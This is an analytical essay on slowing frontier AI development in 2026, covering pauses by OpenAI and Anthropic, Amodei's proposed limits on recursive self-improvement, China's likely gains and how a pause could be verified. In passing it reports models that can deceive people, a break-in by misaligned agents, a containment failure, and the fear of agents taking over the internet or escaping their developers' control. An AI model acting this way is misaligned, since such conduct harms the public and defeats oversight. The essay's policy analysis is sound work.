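OpenAI lost some weeks of sales by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which had come out about a week earlier. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, it might have held first place for a few weeks in October. It still stayed in the leading group, which counts against the fear that a careful company loses its place as soon as it pauses.

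These pauses were short, however, and the one in September followed a failure in OpenAI's own containment. Stopping to repair a fault doesn't necessarily show that a company would stop for a year because its next model looked too dangerous.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model from November to January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees from building models to work on alignment, security and monitoring. It plans to restrict access to its most sensitive models, clean up its training data and replace some software from outside suppliers. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

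Anthropic had also held back models it had already trained. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough, and that it limited its own staff's use of one model.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. That is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because the shares had been trading for only a few weeks and there were rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. The delay was also only partial, since smaller research projects continued and should let the company recover some of the lost time.

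In February, Anthropic warned that a developer that paused alone could make the world less safe. Nine months later, it delayed its own training by six weeks without waiting for rivals to do the same. The delay is compatible with the warning, because six weeks is too short for Anthropic to fall behind the frontier. But it shows that a leading company has more freedom to pause alone than the February policy suggested.

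### Who has called for slowing down together

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the think tank IFP, they said that the companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would bring serious risks, and that governments should build the ability to slow it down. They asked the US government to build that ability through international coordination. Because the signatories' jobs depend on AI progress, their warning is harder to dismiss as self-serving than a company's demand for rules. But they asked for the option to slow down, which people can support while disagreeing about when to use it.

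Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic over its race with OpenAI, wanted to go further. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, he spoke at a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters, where more than 100 people called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. One resignation barely slows a company of Anthropic's size, but if Amodei is right that companies notice what attracts recruits, they should also notice why employees leave.

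In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

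Amodei uses "pacing" to mean leaving enough time between advances to make models safe and let outsiders check them, not stopping all training. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then, unlike today's, couldn't deceive people or carry out attacks well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

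Part of the old argument for building frontier models was that researchers needed dangerous systems to study. If today's models already provide an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, as Amodei puts it, the case for building the next one soon is weaker.

His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent such agreements. Finally, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and has since admitted evaluators from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

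OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within a day or so. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes his promise that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access. In October, OpenAI's policy blueprint also made pacing one of the company's aims. Now that two fierce competitors have both asked for a slower race, it is harder for either to claim that the other makes slowing down impossible.

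#### A limit on AI that improves itself

On 30 November Amodei proposed a five-part law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to independent tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The law would also limit recursive self-improvement and let a regulator hold back training or release if safeguards had fallen behind. He thinks a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one.

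For now, Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that the wait could grow. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks neither wait is long enough and that the whole industry could still come dangerously close to full self-improvement.

A simple calculation suggests that a 14-day waiting period would slow development very little. Suppose a new model lets researchers work twice as fast, so that they build its successor in 120 days. During the waiting period they keep working at the old speed with the old model, so the 14-day wait delays the successor by only 7 days.

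| Waiting period | Days to build the next model | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | – |
| 14 days | 127 | 6% |
| 60 days | 150 | 25% |
| 90 days | 165 | 38% |

If the new model made research ten times as fast, a wait would delay progress by nine-tenths of the wait's length, so the limit would have the most effect when self-improvement was fastest. A fixed waiting period is therefore a sensible way to slow self-improvement, but 14 days wouldn't slow it much.

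Anthropic has promised more detail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company wants policies on the speed of research as well as on dangerous releases.

### The case against pacing

The most common objection is that China would gain. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, approves of President Trump's emphasis on winning. Treasury Secretary Bessent has said that America can't pause because China won't.

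How much China would gain depends on how long America slowed down alone and how much Chinese developers rely on American models. Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models in 2026 mostly fall between four and seven months. If Chinese developers kept working at full speed, a six-week American pause would erase between a fifth and about a third of that lead, and a year's pause would put them ahead. If half their progress came from copying American models, they might gain only three weeks from the six-week pause. On either assumption, America could pause briefly and keep most of its lead, but a long pause would require China's agreement or some other way to hold China back.

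Amodei wants to combine pacing with strict export controls on chips, which would slow China while American companies took more care. But he thinks a complete halt would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

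China called the idea a Cold War tactic. The complaint has some basis, though Beijing has an obvious motive to make it. Amodei is asking China to accept limits on its AI while the United States restricts its access to the chips it needs to catch up. Beijing can see that as an offer to stay behind the United States permanently. American negotiators would have to show China what it would gain from the deal, such as less danger from an American system that escaped its developer's control.

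Other critics accept the need to slow down but don't want the AI companies to lead it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's warning that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when he gave it. A rule that slows every company can benefit the one in front. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. It also criticises his comparison of outside evaluators such as METR with supervisors inside banks, because banks listen to supervisors when the government can punish them, and METR has no power to punish Anthropic.

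How Anthropic treated METR supports this objection. METR had enough access to judge how fast Anthropic was progressing, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see. Evaluators with inside access can discover a broken promise, but someone else must have the power to act on it. Amodei's proposed law would answer much of this objection if Congress passed it, since a government body could then block a model. Without such a law, companies can change their voluntary limits, as Anthropic changed its promise to pause.

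An agreement between companies could also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less because such deals usually raise prices and protect the firms that make them. The companies have asked for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call that request a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that met to discuss delays could also discuss prices or ways to keep out newcomers. A law that set the same limits for everyone would avoid most of this danger, because the companies wouldn't have to negotiate the limits with each other.

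Checking compliance is harder still. Very large training runs need data centres that use enough electricity for outsiders to notice, but outsiders can't easily see whether a company has used a new model to improve the next one on day 10 or day 15. Halting large training runs also doesn't stop all AI development, as Anthropic's smaller projects showed. Inspectors could see more from inside, but they might learn secrets that help a rival or a spy, which would undermine the security the agreement was meant to improve.

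Amodei described two ways to set limits. A government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or forbid a new model until its safeguards are good enough. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for making safer systems. But computing power is easier to measure, and rival governments are more likely to agree on the number of chips in a building than on whether a model is safe. A treaty with China would therefore probably have to start with chips, though a domestic law could rely on judgements about safeguards.

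### What an agreement must contain

Defenders build first because they expect attackers to get a stronger model soon. An agreement to slow down removes the need to build first only if it gives defenders good reason to expect that attackers won't get one soon.

A joint slowdown would have to include every developer close to the frontier, including Chinese ones. It would also have to limit the publication of model weights, since criminals and terrorists depend on models that others release. If the leading American companies all stopped for a year while Z.ai published a model stronger than any the defenders had, the defenders would be worse off than if they had kept working. Countries could restrict only the open-weight models that crossed an agreed level of danger.

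Inspectors would need to catch cheaters before they gained much advantage. If inspectors took three months to notice a secret training run and the other developers took another month to restart, the cheater could gain about four months, which is as long as some estimates of the whole American lead. With monthly inspections, the gain falls to about two months. Public reports every three to six months, which Anthropic promises now, would be too slow on their own.

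Governments have made only small preparations for this. The United States and China have a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they can't use it to confirm that anyone has stopped training. IFP recommends that the two governments use their AI dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare verification methods. It also wants national AI institutes to develop the necessary technology together. This work could start before the two governments agree on any limit, and it would make an eventual agreement more believable.

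Cheating would also have to carry a penalty. A company could lose its licence or its access to chips. A state is harder to punish, so the main deterrent would be the threat that the others would resume work at once. To make that threat credible, they would have to keep staff and data centres ready during the pause, which would be expensive and would worry anyone who suspected they were about to restart.

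The parties would need to decide in advance what would end the pause. An end date alone would let developers wait and then train the same dangerous model. A better condition would be evidence that developers could contain the next model and that defenders had fixed most of the serious flaws already reported to them. Without such a condition, the developer most eager to resume would keep arguing that it was time to do so.

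No agreement could recall models that are already public. Anyone can keep a copy of GLM-5.3, so defenders would still have to fix the flaws it can find, but they could do that with the models they already have. Their fixes would also protect people for longer, because attackers would not soon get a stronger model that could find the flaws defenders had missed.
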